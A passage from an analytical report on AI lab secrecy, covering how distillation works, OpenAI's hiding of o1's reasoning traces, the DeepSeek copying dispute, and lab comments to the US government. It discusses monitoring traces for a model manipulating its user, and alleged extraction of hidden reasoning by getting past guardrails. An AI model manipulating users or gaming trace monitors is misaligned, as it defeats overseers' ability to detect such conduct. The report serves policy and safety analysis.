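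Amodei denied that his views were new, telling Schneider that keeping America ahead of China had long seemed very important to him and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it", although he had already published his coalition plan in October. He told the Council that he had been saying such things privately to some people for quite a while. Schneider also recalled a podcast from about 2023 on which Amodei had said that a state would succeed in stealing weights if that was its top priority.

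He went further about the scaling policy, saying that "a lot of what we were thinking about" when Anthropic wrote it was competition between America and China. The 2023 text does not mention this competition, and it requires no serious protection against states until ASL-4. In February 2025 Anthropic was still at ASL-2, which Amodei called strong but "relatively ordinary" security for a technology company. The policy fits a fear of misuse better, because a lab that mainly feared China catching up would have wanted to protect its methods from Chinese spies straight away, however harmless its current models were. Anthropic may have done more than the policy required, but Amodei told the Council only that it was "doing various things".

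## Hidden reasoning traces and the distillation charge against DeepSeek, 2024 to 2025

Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of American ones, but in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that the Chinese company had copied from its models. OpenAI had been hiding its newest models' reasoning traces from customers since September 2024. It gave three reasons when it announced that decision, none of which concerned China.

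### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer who wants to use a commercial chatbot as the teacher needs three steps:

1. Collect a large number of prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save what it writes, preferably after discarding the wrong answers.
3. Train the student to make those outputs more probable when it receives the same prompts.

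A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's output, the third step adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

where p is the probability the student gives to each token after the ones before it. L would be zero if the student were certain to write exactly what the teacher wrote, and it grows as the teacher's tokens become less probable. Developers use the same formula to train models on text by people. It counts as distillation here only because another model wrote the text.

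In the original method, described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to the options it did not choose, which the paper calls soft targets. In a speech-recognition experiment, a model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels reached 44.5% accuracy on new recordings. With soft targets from a model that had seen all the data, it reached 57%, close to the 58.9% that the full dataset gave. In *In Teacher We Trust* (2016), which applies the method to spotting pedestrians in images, the student minimises L_soft + λL_hard, where L_soft measures its distance from the teacher's probabilities, L_hard measures its distance from the correct labels, and λ sets the weight of the labels.

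A company that sells access to a model can withhold most or all of those probabilities, so a rival has to work mainly from text. A reasoning trace makes up for some of the missing information. For the prompt 17 × 24, a student trained only on the answer "408" can reduce its loss by memorising the number. If the training text also includes the steps, "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408", the student reduces its loss by getting better at splitting up a product, which also helps with 17 × 25.

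The difference is much greater on hard problems. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils that AI developers use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each carries at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), however hard the problem. A trace for the same problem can include the choice of method, the intermediate results, an error and the check that exposed it. The average mathematics example in the data that DeepSeek used for its own distillation was about 6,100 tokens long, and each token adds a term to L.

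Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, gives a model less information per attempt. The model tries to solve a problem, a program checks the answer, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek's version makes 16 attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the others:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve occasionally. By training on a trace, the model can learn a solution it would never have found itself.

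### Distillation and reinforcement learning on the same small model

DeepSeek compared two training methods in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's traces. The supplement compares that model with a Qwen model of the same size that learned from R1.

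| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model outscored the one trained with reinforcement learning on every test, by the most in contest mathematics and programming. The reinforcement learning was reasonably well done, since the model it produced roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, though it did worse than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

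The comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher, which a distiller who copies someone else's model doesn't pay either. It also doesn't include a student trained on R1's final answers without its traces, which would have directly tested what a lab protects by hiding them. The case that the traces produced most of the student's improvement therefore rests partly on the argument above about information, and partly on how differently models behave with and without long reasoning. On a set of 2024 contest problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%.

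DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If that is right, reasoning traces are most useful to companies that are behind, and leading labs have good commercial reasons to hide theirs.

### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's traces

OpenAI announced its o1 models on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explained that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to recognise its mistakes, break down difficult steps and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, against 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published several of o1's reasoning traces as examples, but users would otherwise see only a summary written by a model.

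It had made this decision, it wrote, after weighing "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

OpenAI said it might one day monitor the traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user. This works only if training has not taught the model to write traces that look good. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the model to make its traces comply with its policies or please users. It did not want to show users the raw traces that resulted, which connects the monitoring reason to the one about user experience.

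Of the three reasons, only competitive advantage is a rationale this report follows. Monitoring is a safety reason, but it concerns danger from the model itself rather than from people who misuse it. OpenAI did not say which reason mattered most. Its GPT-4 report had left the same question open, but Sutskever answered it in interviews.

OpenAI did not mention China when it explained in September why it was hiding o1's traces, even though Altman had called for better security to keep the American-led coalition ahead in a Washington Post article less than two months earlier. OpenAI could easily have said that Chinese labs would train on the traces. But Altman was writing for politicians and the general public, whereas the o1 announcement was mainly for developers and customers, to whom an argument about competition or product quality would seem more natural.

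Some of those customers objected. On the day of the release, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read notes on language models, complained that developers had to pay for text they could not see. OpenAI billed the hidden tokens as output and suggested setting aside about 25,000 of them per request. Willison (2024) wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that hiding how a model had handled a complex prompt "feels like a big step backwards" for anyone who builds on the model. He interpreted "competitive advantage" as a wish to keep other models from being trained on o1's reasoning. OpenAI hadn't said this explicitly, but it is hard to see what else it could have meant.

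User experience is a poor reason for refusing someone like Willison, who would gladly have accepted an untidy trace. The monitoring reason is better than it may look. Monitoring only requires OpenAI to leave the traces unaltered, which it could do while publishing them. But a company that shows traces to customers will be tempted to improve them for readers, which makes them worse evidence of how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek made such changes to R1's traces. It rewarded the model for keeping to one language, although this slightly reduced performance. It also had people rewrite early traces in a more conversational style, and conceded that the resulting first-person voice might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

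OpenAI's own practice was somewhat less strict than its argument for leaving the traces alone. In the same announcement, it reported that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in context. The two may be compatible if OpenAI taught the rules without penalising particular traces, but it did not explain how.

The commercial rationale best explains why OpenAI's restriction on raw traces was so broad, whatever first prompted it. OpenAI had offered GPT-2 to research partners in 2019, but it did not offer raw traces even to developers who asked for them and agreed to conditions. Monitoring and user experience do not explain this, but competition does, because a rival could pose as such a developer.

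### DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1

DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's weights in January 2025, so anyone could download the model and read everything it wrote before an answer. It also released smaller models trained on R1's traces, and hoped they would help others build better reasoning models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the Nature supplement, the company trained R1 in stages:

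- It began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model that had learned to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. It gave the model no example traces. The result, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME during training. Its traces grew longer, it began to re-examine its own steps, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. It also mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read.
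- To get a more readable model, DeepSeek collected a few thousand example traces, a step it calls the cold start. R1-Zero wrote the originals, and DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators tidied them. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these and then did more reinforcement learning.
- It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation, partly from the data behind DeepSeek-V3. These are the 800,000 examples it later used for the small models.
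- After fine-tuning on them, it finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

R1-Zero is the stage that matters most to the dispute with OpenAI. If DeepSeek described it accurately, the model acquired most of its skill in mathematics by trial and error, starting from a base model that could already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek would then have needed little from o1 beyond the knowledge that reinforcement learning on traces worked, which OpenAI had announced.

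### OpenAI's accusation in January 2025

R1's release sent the American stock market down sharply. Within days, on 29 January, an OpenAI spokesperson said DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" based its work on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it knew "groups in the PRC" were working to replicate advanced American models, through distillation and other methods. OpenAI was less certain about DeepSeek, saying only that it was reviewing indications about the company.

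David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was less careful, telling Fox News that there was evidence DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*).

OpenAI published none of this evidence at the time. It told the Financial Times that it had found signs of distillation but declined to give details, according to AIN (2025), a Ukrainian technology site. AIN adds that distillation is common in the industry, and that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. The most specific claim came from Bloomberg, as cited in Xataka On's *OpenAI Has Blatantly Used Anything Online to Train Its AI Models*. Bloomberg reported that the previous autumn, OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had investigated accounts they suspected DeepSeek's developers of using. If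 so, OpenAI was already worried about copying by a Chinese company at about the time it launched o1 and cited "competitive advantage".

This matters for whether OpenAI's reasons changed. Both statements concern the same act and the same damage, since a Chinese firm that trained on o1's traces would have hurt OpenAI's competitive advantage in September just as it would in January. OpenAI spoke of its own advantage in September, but by January it was speaking of "advanced U.S. AI models" and identifying the culprits by country. It also said that companies elsewhere were trying to do the same, which suggests that nationality was not its only concern.

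The January statement, however, is an accusation and does not count as a reason for secrecy under this report's test, because OpenAI was not explaining why it withheld anything. Anthropic had also already raised the worry in its 2023 scaling policy.

### The House committee's report

In April, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, "stealing from leading U.S. AI models". The committee called the company a profound threat to national security and accused it of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers and relying on restricted Nvidia chips.

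The finding on distillation relied heavily on what American labs told the committee, and their claims were stronger than OpenAI's had been in January:

- Leading American AI companies had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had distilled their models, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025).
- An OpenAI executive wrote that an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning outputs. CyberScoop quotes the letter.
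- OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek had used its models to grade responses, according to Claims Journal (2025).
- It said that R1's reasoning resembled that of its own models in structure and phrasing, as CTech, an Israeli technology site, reported.

The second claim is the most serious. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had got past the safeguards that hid the reasoning of OpenAI's models. But "reasoning outputs" could mean o1's raw traces, the summaries, or the ordinary step-by-step answers that many models give on request, and what a student model would learn from each differs greatly.

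The resemblance is weak evidence of distillation. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, which could explain similar phrases without deliberate copying. Reinforcement learning may also lead models trained on much the same web text to behave in similar ways, such as stopping to check a step.

OpenAI's internal review deserves some weight because the company could know better than any outsider what had happened on its own service. But OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the outcome, since a finding of theft damaged the reputation of its strongest new competitor. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the committee wanted new restrictions on the export of AI models to China. Neither OpenAI nor the committee gave outsiders the account records they would need to check the claim.

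The law did not clearly support the committee's word "unlawful". The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) wrote that a copyright claim could be hard to prove, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's outputs. Breaking OpenAI's terms of service would be a breach of contract, which is a lesser charge than theft.

The committee opened its summary by citing an unnamed American AI executive, who said the country's lead over China was closer to three months than to the 18 months some in the industry claimed. Its main recommendations were tighter export controls and preparation for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. They did not include hiding reasoning traces. A year later, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, repeated the committee's phrase "highly likely" in testimony to it. By then, Google and Anthropic had also written publicly about distillation.

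### DeepSeek's reply in Nature

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the supplement, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It admitted that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of the base model's training.

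Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples. But other labs had tried to reproduce DeepSeek's recipe, and their results suggested to him that the recipe was good enough without such examples. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that the company had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review.

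DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and its two denials cover only the text that trained the base model and the reasoning examples. They do not rule out that OpenAI's models wrote some of the 200,000 examples on other subjects or graded DeepSeek's attempts. DeepSeek says that fixed rules and test programs checked most of the mathematics and code, and that DeepSeek-V3 judged much of the rest. This account conflicts with what OpenAI told the committee, unless OpenAI was describing other work by DeepSeek's staff.

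Text generated by OpenAI's models could also have reached DeepSeek through outside suppliers. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it obtains proprietary datasets from third parties under signed agreements. A supplier could include such text without telling DeepSeek.

### Whether DeepSeek could have copied traces that o1 did not show

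OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning traces since the first version's release, so DeepSeek cannot simply have collected them and trained R1 on them. DeepSeek could have copied other things, some of them easy to get.

| Material | Whether DeepSeek could get it | What it could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| o1's raw traces | Only the few that OpenAI printed, unless DeepSeek got past the safeguards | In large numbers, much of o1's skill; in small numbers, a readable style |
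| o1's answers and summaries | Yes, through OpenAI's products | Correct answers to check R1's attempts against, and some of the ideas |
| Answers by older models such as GPT-4o | Yes | General writing and instruction-following, but little long reasoning |
| Text by OpenAI's models on the web | Yes, and DeepSeek admits that its data included it | Some knowledge and phrasing |

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces but, to compensate, taught the model to repeat any useful ideas from them in its answers. A student model could learn something from these ideas, though not how o1 had found them. Reinforcement learning also needs problems with known answers, and a lab without an answer key could have used o1 to write one. Hiding the traces would not have prevented this. Using o1 this way would have helped DeepSeek without putting any OpenAI traces into its training data, so it is compatible with both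 the denial in Nature and OpenAI's claim about grading.

Raw traces would have been most useful to DeepSeek either for the cold start, which needed only a few thousand examples, or for the stage that used 600,000 reasoning examples. At the average lengths DeepSeek reports, replacing all 600,000 with stolen ones would have meant extracting about 4 billion tokens that OpenAI was trying to hide, and OpenAI would probably have noticed. A leak large enough for the cold start is much more plausible.

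Yet the cold start can explain little of R1's ability in mathematics. R1-Zero, which had no cold start, scored 77.9% on AIME, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. The later stages mattered more for programming. R1-Zero solved about 59% of medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems, and R1 solved about 83%. Copied traces could have contributed to that gain, but DeepSeek's own 600,000 examples and the further reinforcement learning are enough to explain it.

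The argument then depends on whether DeepSeek has described R1-Zero accurately. The model's weights are public, so outsiders can confirm what it can do but not how it was trained. DeepSeek tried to address this doubt by experimenting on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1, so the base model cannot have been trained on o1's reasoning, even by accident. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary version of the same model and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

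This result shows that a model can learn to reason better without examples from o1, but not that the method alone is enough for a model to reach 78%. DeepSeek also reported that its early attempts with small models brought no improvement on AIME. It attributes the difference to scale, since R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion parameters. The replications Tunstall mentioned are better evidence because the people who ran them have no stake in DeepSeek's reputation.

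DeepSeek probably did not need o1's traces to build R1. It may still have used some of OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI claimed after an internal review, and a company in a hurry had good reason to. Only OpenAI's account records or DeepSeek's training data could show how much it used.

Whichever side is right, DeepSeek released R1 within about four months of the first o1 model, so hiding the traces did not hold Chinese developers back for long. DeepSeek either did not need the traces or copied them despite OpenAI's safeguards. R1's release also made the secret less valuable, because any company that wanted to distil reasoning of roughly o1's quality could now run R1 on its own computers and collect as many traces as it liked. After that, OpenAI's secrecy could protect only the improvements in its newer models.

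### The objection that American labs train on other people's work

Many commentators thought OpenAI was poorly placed to make the accusation. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and other American companies were facing numerous lawsuits over protected material in their own training data. Gizmodo wrote, "There is no violin small enough for OpenAI." Xataka On added that OpenAI had often broken other platforms' terms of service when it gathered data. This is a closer parallel, because the firmest part of the case against DeepSeek was also a breach of terms.

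The objection shows that OpenAI was inconsistent, but it is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek copied anything. OpenAI could answer that reading the web is different from imitating a single product to compete with it. A newspaper suing OpenAI might reply that a chatbot that summarises the news also competes with the newspaper. Courts had not settled either argument when the committee published its report. A lab hoping to win its own copyright cases therefore had reason to be careful about calling distillation theft.

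A company that claims the right to train on almost anything it can read must expect others to train on what it publishes, so its safest course is to publish less. OpenAI avoided this difficulty by hiding o1's reasoning traces in 2024. Competition, the reason Sutskever gave in 2023 for keeping training data secret, was enough to justify hiding them, and it would apply equally to a company copying the model in California or in China.

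## What the labs told the US government, 2023 to 2025

When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces in 2024, it explained the decision to developers and customers. Labs also explain their positions to the US government in written comments, which the government often requests before it settles a policy. These comments are easier to compare than essays and interviews because the same companies submitted them several times between 2023 and 2025.

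But officials asked different questions each time. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked how outsiders could be sure that AI systems were legal, safe and otherwise trustworthy. Early in 2024 NTIA asked about the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD, the federal office that gathered the replies. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials had by then made clear that beating China was a major priority. Some of the labs' later talk about China therefore reflects the change in what officials asked.

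### Accountability and its limits, June 2023

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) warned that the risks of capable models would grow, particularly "if under direction from a malicious actor" or if a model did not share human values. It did not mention China. It supported licences for future generations of the most capable models, and suggested that licence holders might have to assess the risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. Developers might also have to tell the government about large training runs, and OpenAI thought it crucial to keep that information secure.

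OpenAI wrote this three months after withholding GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and it did not defend that decision. It called transparency important and pointed to its system cards. It argued that a system card should, in most cases, describe a whole system, including its usage rules and monitoring, "rather than focusing solely on the model itself". This makes sense for someone who wants to know what ChatGPT will do. It also suited OpenAI, because a company can describe a system's effects without revealing any of the details OpenAI had withheld.

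Anthropic asked for more compulsory disclosure than OpenAI did, but also gave more reasons to limit it. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) proposed that developers register every training run above about 10^26 operations with their own government before starting. Each entry could include the model's size, the total computing power, a safety plan and the names of the responsible staff. The government would keep the register confidential and protect it against "theft or espionage". Biden's executive order used the same threshold four months later.

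Anthropic also wanted companies to disclose how they test their models and what they find, but not publicly if that would compromise intellectual property. It warned that audits and disclosures about training runs could expose trade secrets, which might speed up "race dynamics between AI developers or adversarial states" and show attackers where a system was weak. It therefore said the government should "narrowly tailor" compulsory disclosures and ask for the minimum it needs to check a system.

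This passage gives a reason for secrecy, although it is about what the law should require, not about Anthropic's own papers. The reference to "adversarial states" is close to the national-security rationale. But Anthropic listed rival developers first, and racing was the harm it had already cited in March when it explained why it generally did not publish capabilities research. Anthropic did not name China anywhere in the 21 pages, but it did write, more than a month before its July post on securing frontier models, that a lab's intellectual property "could pose a national security threat if stolen" from an auditor.

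An auditor who holds a model's weights could leak them, so Anthropic was building an interface through which the Alignment Research Center could train Claude further without holding them. A little more training can reveal abilities that an auditor may miss when limited to questioning a model like an ordinary customer. The centre had been unable to train GPT-4 further when it tested that model. Anthropic expected that future tests would look inside a model and might still need the weights themselves.

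### Open weights, March 2024

NTIA's second consultation was about whether companies should publish their models' weights, so labs had to discuss withholding them. OpenAI (2024) said it had offered GPT-3 only through an interface for developers in 2020 because selling access paid for its research and because it could respond to misuse by changing or cutting off access. It could not have done that after publishing the weights.

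OpenAI's main example was a recent case in which it and Microsoft had found several groups of state hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI noticing. This was still an argument about misuse, although the hackers worked for states, which OpenAI did not name.

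The example supports OpenAI's policy, but the rest of the comment limits how much danger OpenAI could claim. An OpenAI study had found that GPT-4 posed no significant extra risk of helping people create biological threats, and the company did not rate even its best models as especially risky. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for selling access, which did not depend on how dangerous the models were.

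OpenAI also expected secrecy to be temporary. It thought that today's frontier capabilities would "eventually proliferate widely", including to "countries of concern to the United States", which was the closest it came to mentioning China. It wanted society to prepare in the meantime, for example by giving operators of power grids and similar systems early access to new models, or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. It compared this to security researchers' custom of keeping a software flaw quiet until the maker has had time to fix it. A lab that withholds a model for this reason can release it once the defences are ready, but a lab that wants to stay ahead of a rival state has no similar stopping point.

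Meta answered the same questions in the same month and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Meta (2024) wrote that the most severe risk was the United States restricting open models while other countries kept supporting them. Developers abroad would then build on foreign models, which might not reflect American values. As a warning, it cited Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which it thought had come to dominate a market partly because unclear US rules discouraged American firms from helping to set 5G standards. In a footnote, it listed strong models from Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, and one from the United Arab Emirates.

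In the filings discussed here, Meta was the first to use competition with Chinese companies as an argument, and it did so to defend publishing model weights. Meta made the argument during the Biden administration, in reply to a question about risks and benefits. OpenAI did not mention China in the same consultation.

The two companies also disagreed about how to deal with abuse. Meta argued that a large community examines an open model for flaws, while the owner of a closed model has to find every problem alone because other people who find one are unlikely to report it. But it conceded that a developer cannot send a fix to people who have already downloaded the weights. OpenAI's position is stronger for catching a particular abuser, because a lab cannot see who is using downloaded weights, while Meta's is stronger for finding ordinary flaws quickly.

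Meta called the safety of closed models an illusion because thieves or careless staff might release the weights anyway. It cited the arrest of Linwei Ding that month as evidence that insiders are a danger. Ding took hardware and software designs, not weights, so his case is a poor example of a leaked model. The argument is also weak because a closed model that might leak is still harder for a criminal to get than one that anybody can download.

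Yet Meta gave more specific reasons for withholding things than most closed labs did:

- It did not publish its training datasets alongside its weights, because they could expose personal information.
- It had released only a demonstration and a paper for Audiobox, a sound generator, because people might use it to imitate someone's voice. A small group of researchers could use the model itself.
- It accepted that publishing a model might not make business sense, since the next generation could cost more than $1 billion to train.

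These are reasons of privacy, misuse and commerce. Meta did not hold back anything on the list because of a foreign state.

### OpenAI's case against "CCP-built" AI

The replies on the Action Plan were due on 15 March 2025. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the government received more than 8,000. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the company's submission on 13 March.

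OpenAI had not mentioned China in either of its two NTIA comments. In this 15-page comment, Lehane referred to China, the People's Republic or the CCP more than 30 times. He described a contest between "American-led AI built on democratic principles" and "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", and wrote that the CCP was determined to overtake America by 2030. He thought America was still ahead, but that DeepSeek's R1 showed the lead was narrow and shrinking.

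Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He pointed out that Chinese law obliges the company to hand over user data on demand, and that the CCP could force it to manipulate its models. These are good reasons not to run a power station on DeepSeek's software, but they show only that the Chinese state could control the company, which is weaker than Lehane's claim that it already did. The warning about user data also applies mainly to DeepSeek's own services, because someone who runs R1 on a private computer need not send DeepSeek anything.

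The submission claims that DeepSeek's models are more likely than American ones to explain how to commit identity fraud and intellectual property theft, which is a complaint about misuse. He attributed this to the CCP's attitude to American property rights, but weak safety training would explain it equally well. He did not repeat OpenAI's accusation, made six weeks earlier, that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

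Rivalry with China supported all five groups of requests in the submission:

1. Federal protection from state AI laws, which Lehane said Chinese companies could ignore more easily. He counted 781 proposed bills that year.
2. Export rules that would let more countries buy American AI while keeping it from China.
3. A legal right to train on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
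4. Help with building data centres, power lines and a trained workforce.
5. Faster purchases of AI by federal agencies, including custom models for national security.

Little of this concerns theft. Under the first heading, Lehane asked the government to give AI companies "classified threat intelligence" about dangers that frontier models could make worse, such as cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons, and about spying by states, such as "economic espionage by China". OpenAI still mentioned the misuse it had stressed in 2023 and 2024, but now in the same sentence as Chinese espionage.

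He raised theft again when discussing export rules. OpenAI wanted allied countries to buy as much American AI as possible, and he asked for rules to protect model weights and chip designs in data centres in those countries from China and others. The sales plan is partly why such protection is needed, because a company that runs its models in more countries has more places to guard.

Lehane wrote that open versus closed AI was "a false choice" and that America needed both. OpenAI had said almost the same to NTIA a year earlier, but for different reasons. In 2024 it had praised open weights because academics could study them and users could adapt them, and had defended closed models because it could catch people who misused them. In 2025 its reason for supporting both was to encourage the "building of AI on American rails" by other countries. Lehane left open whether there should be controls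 on exporting weights, but wanted any such controls to balance protecting American property against spreading American models.

OpenAI supported compulsory licences in 2023, but in 2025 it wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the government, and protection from state laws for companies that joined. It asked for strong safeguards for any information those companies shared, but did not explain why a lab should keep that information from the public.

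### Anthropic's argument from export controls

Anthropic (2025) had submitted its reply a week earlier, on 6 March. It also wanted America to stay "dominant over China", but used the words "China" and "Chinese" only six times in ten pages. It used neither word in the section on lab security, where it wrote of adversaries, foreign actors and "certain nations" that could not buy advanced chips.

That section contains the most developed argument about theft in any of these filings. Export controls are meant to deny China the chips to train a frontier model, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of that training without needing the chips. Anthropic concluded that the theft of "even a single frontier model could significantly harm the entire export control regime".

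Anthropic also objected that US rules let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Amodei had written in January that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A thief who copied that model would therefore get something that cost roughly as much to train as one of the chip orders Anthropic wanted officials to review.

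However, the comparison overstates what the thief gains. A buyer can use the chips for years to train many models, while the thief gets one model that immediately starts to become outdated. The thief also needs chips to run the model, and can run more copies with more chips. Anthropic made this point elsewhere in the submission when it asked the government to stop sales of the H20 to China. The H20 is a weaker chip, but Anthropic said it excelled at generating text, and wanted the sales stopped because modern training methods depend so much on running models. One theft would therefore damage the controls, as Anthropic claimed, but would not undo them.

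To prevent such thefts, Anthropic asked for:

- classified and unclassified channels between frontier labs and the intelligence agencies, like those that already serve critical infrastructure
- joint monitoring of what adversaries' AI can do, with help from allied agencies
- faster security clearances for staff
- new federal standards for the security of AI data centres, and for encryption that protects weights even while a model is running
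- security requirements in government contracts, an idea from its July 2023 post.

Besides the threat from Chinese hackers, Anthropic warned that if America ran short of electricity, labs might move model weights to authoritarian countries that offered cheap power, where the government could steal or seize them. It cited articles about data centres in the Middle East.

In the same submission, Anthropic asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". This was the closest any lab came in March 2025 to asking for a legal limit on publication. If the restrictions covered open weights, they would effectively ban their publication, since anyone abroad can download a published file. Anthropic did not say which weights it meant or whether open models would count. It published none of its flagship models' weights, so such a ban would have restricted competitors such as Meta much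 more than Anthropic.

Anthropic treated biological misuse as a separate danger. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development. It also repeated Amodei's complaint from February that R1 readily answered questions about such weapons. It used both findings to argue that the government should test powerful models, "foreign or domestic". This part of its case did not depend on rivalry with China, because an American model that helped a terrorist would worry Anthropic as much as a Chinese one.

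In its conclusion, Anthropic asked the government to encourage companies to "share more information" about how they develop and test models and how they prevent theft. The information would mainly help officials, but some of it would presumably become public through the common disclosure standard Anthropic had in mind. This request is in slight tension with its 2023 warning about disclosing too much, but the two positions are compatible if labs describe their methods in general terms and withhold details that would help a rival.

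### Google, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum

Google wanted policies that would "secure America's position as an AI powerhouse", and put investment and energy supply first. In its submission, it also asked the government to oppose compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products, or show adversaries how to get round a model's protections. The first two reasons are commercial. The third concerns people who break a model's safeguards to misuse it, so the "adversaries" need not be states trying to catch up.

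Meta also replied, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes it as calling open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta argued that export controls on such models would take America out of the race and let companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. It had made the same argument in 2024, but China, then a minor point, was now the main claim. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention that researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

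Within days of each other, three labs gave the same office different advice on exports of model weights. Anthropic wanted restrictions on some weights, Meta opposed them for open models, and OpenAI wanted any controls to be balanced. Each position suited the way the company sold or shared its models. All three appealed to American leadership, so that goal does little to settle what a lab should publish.

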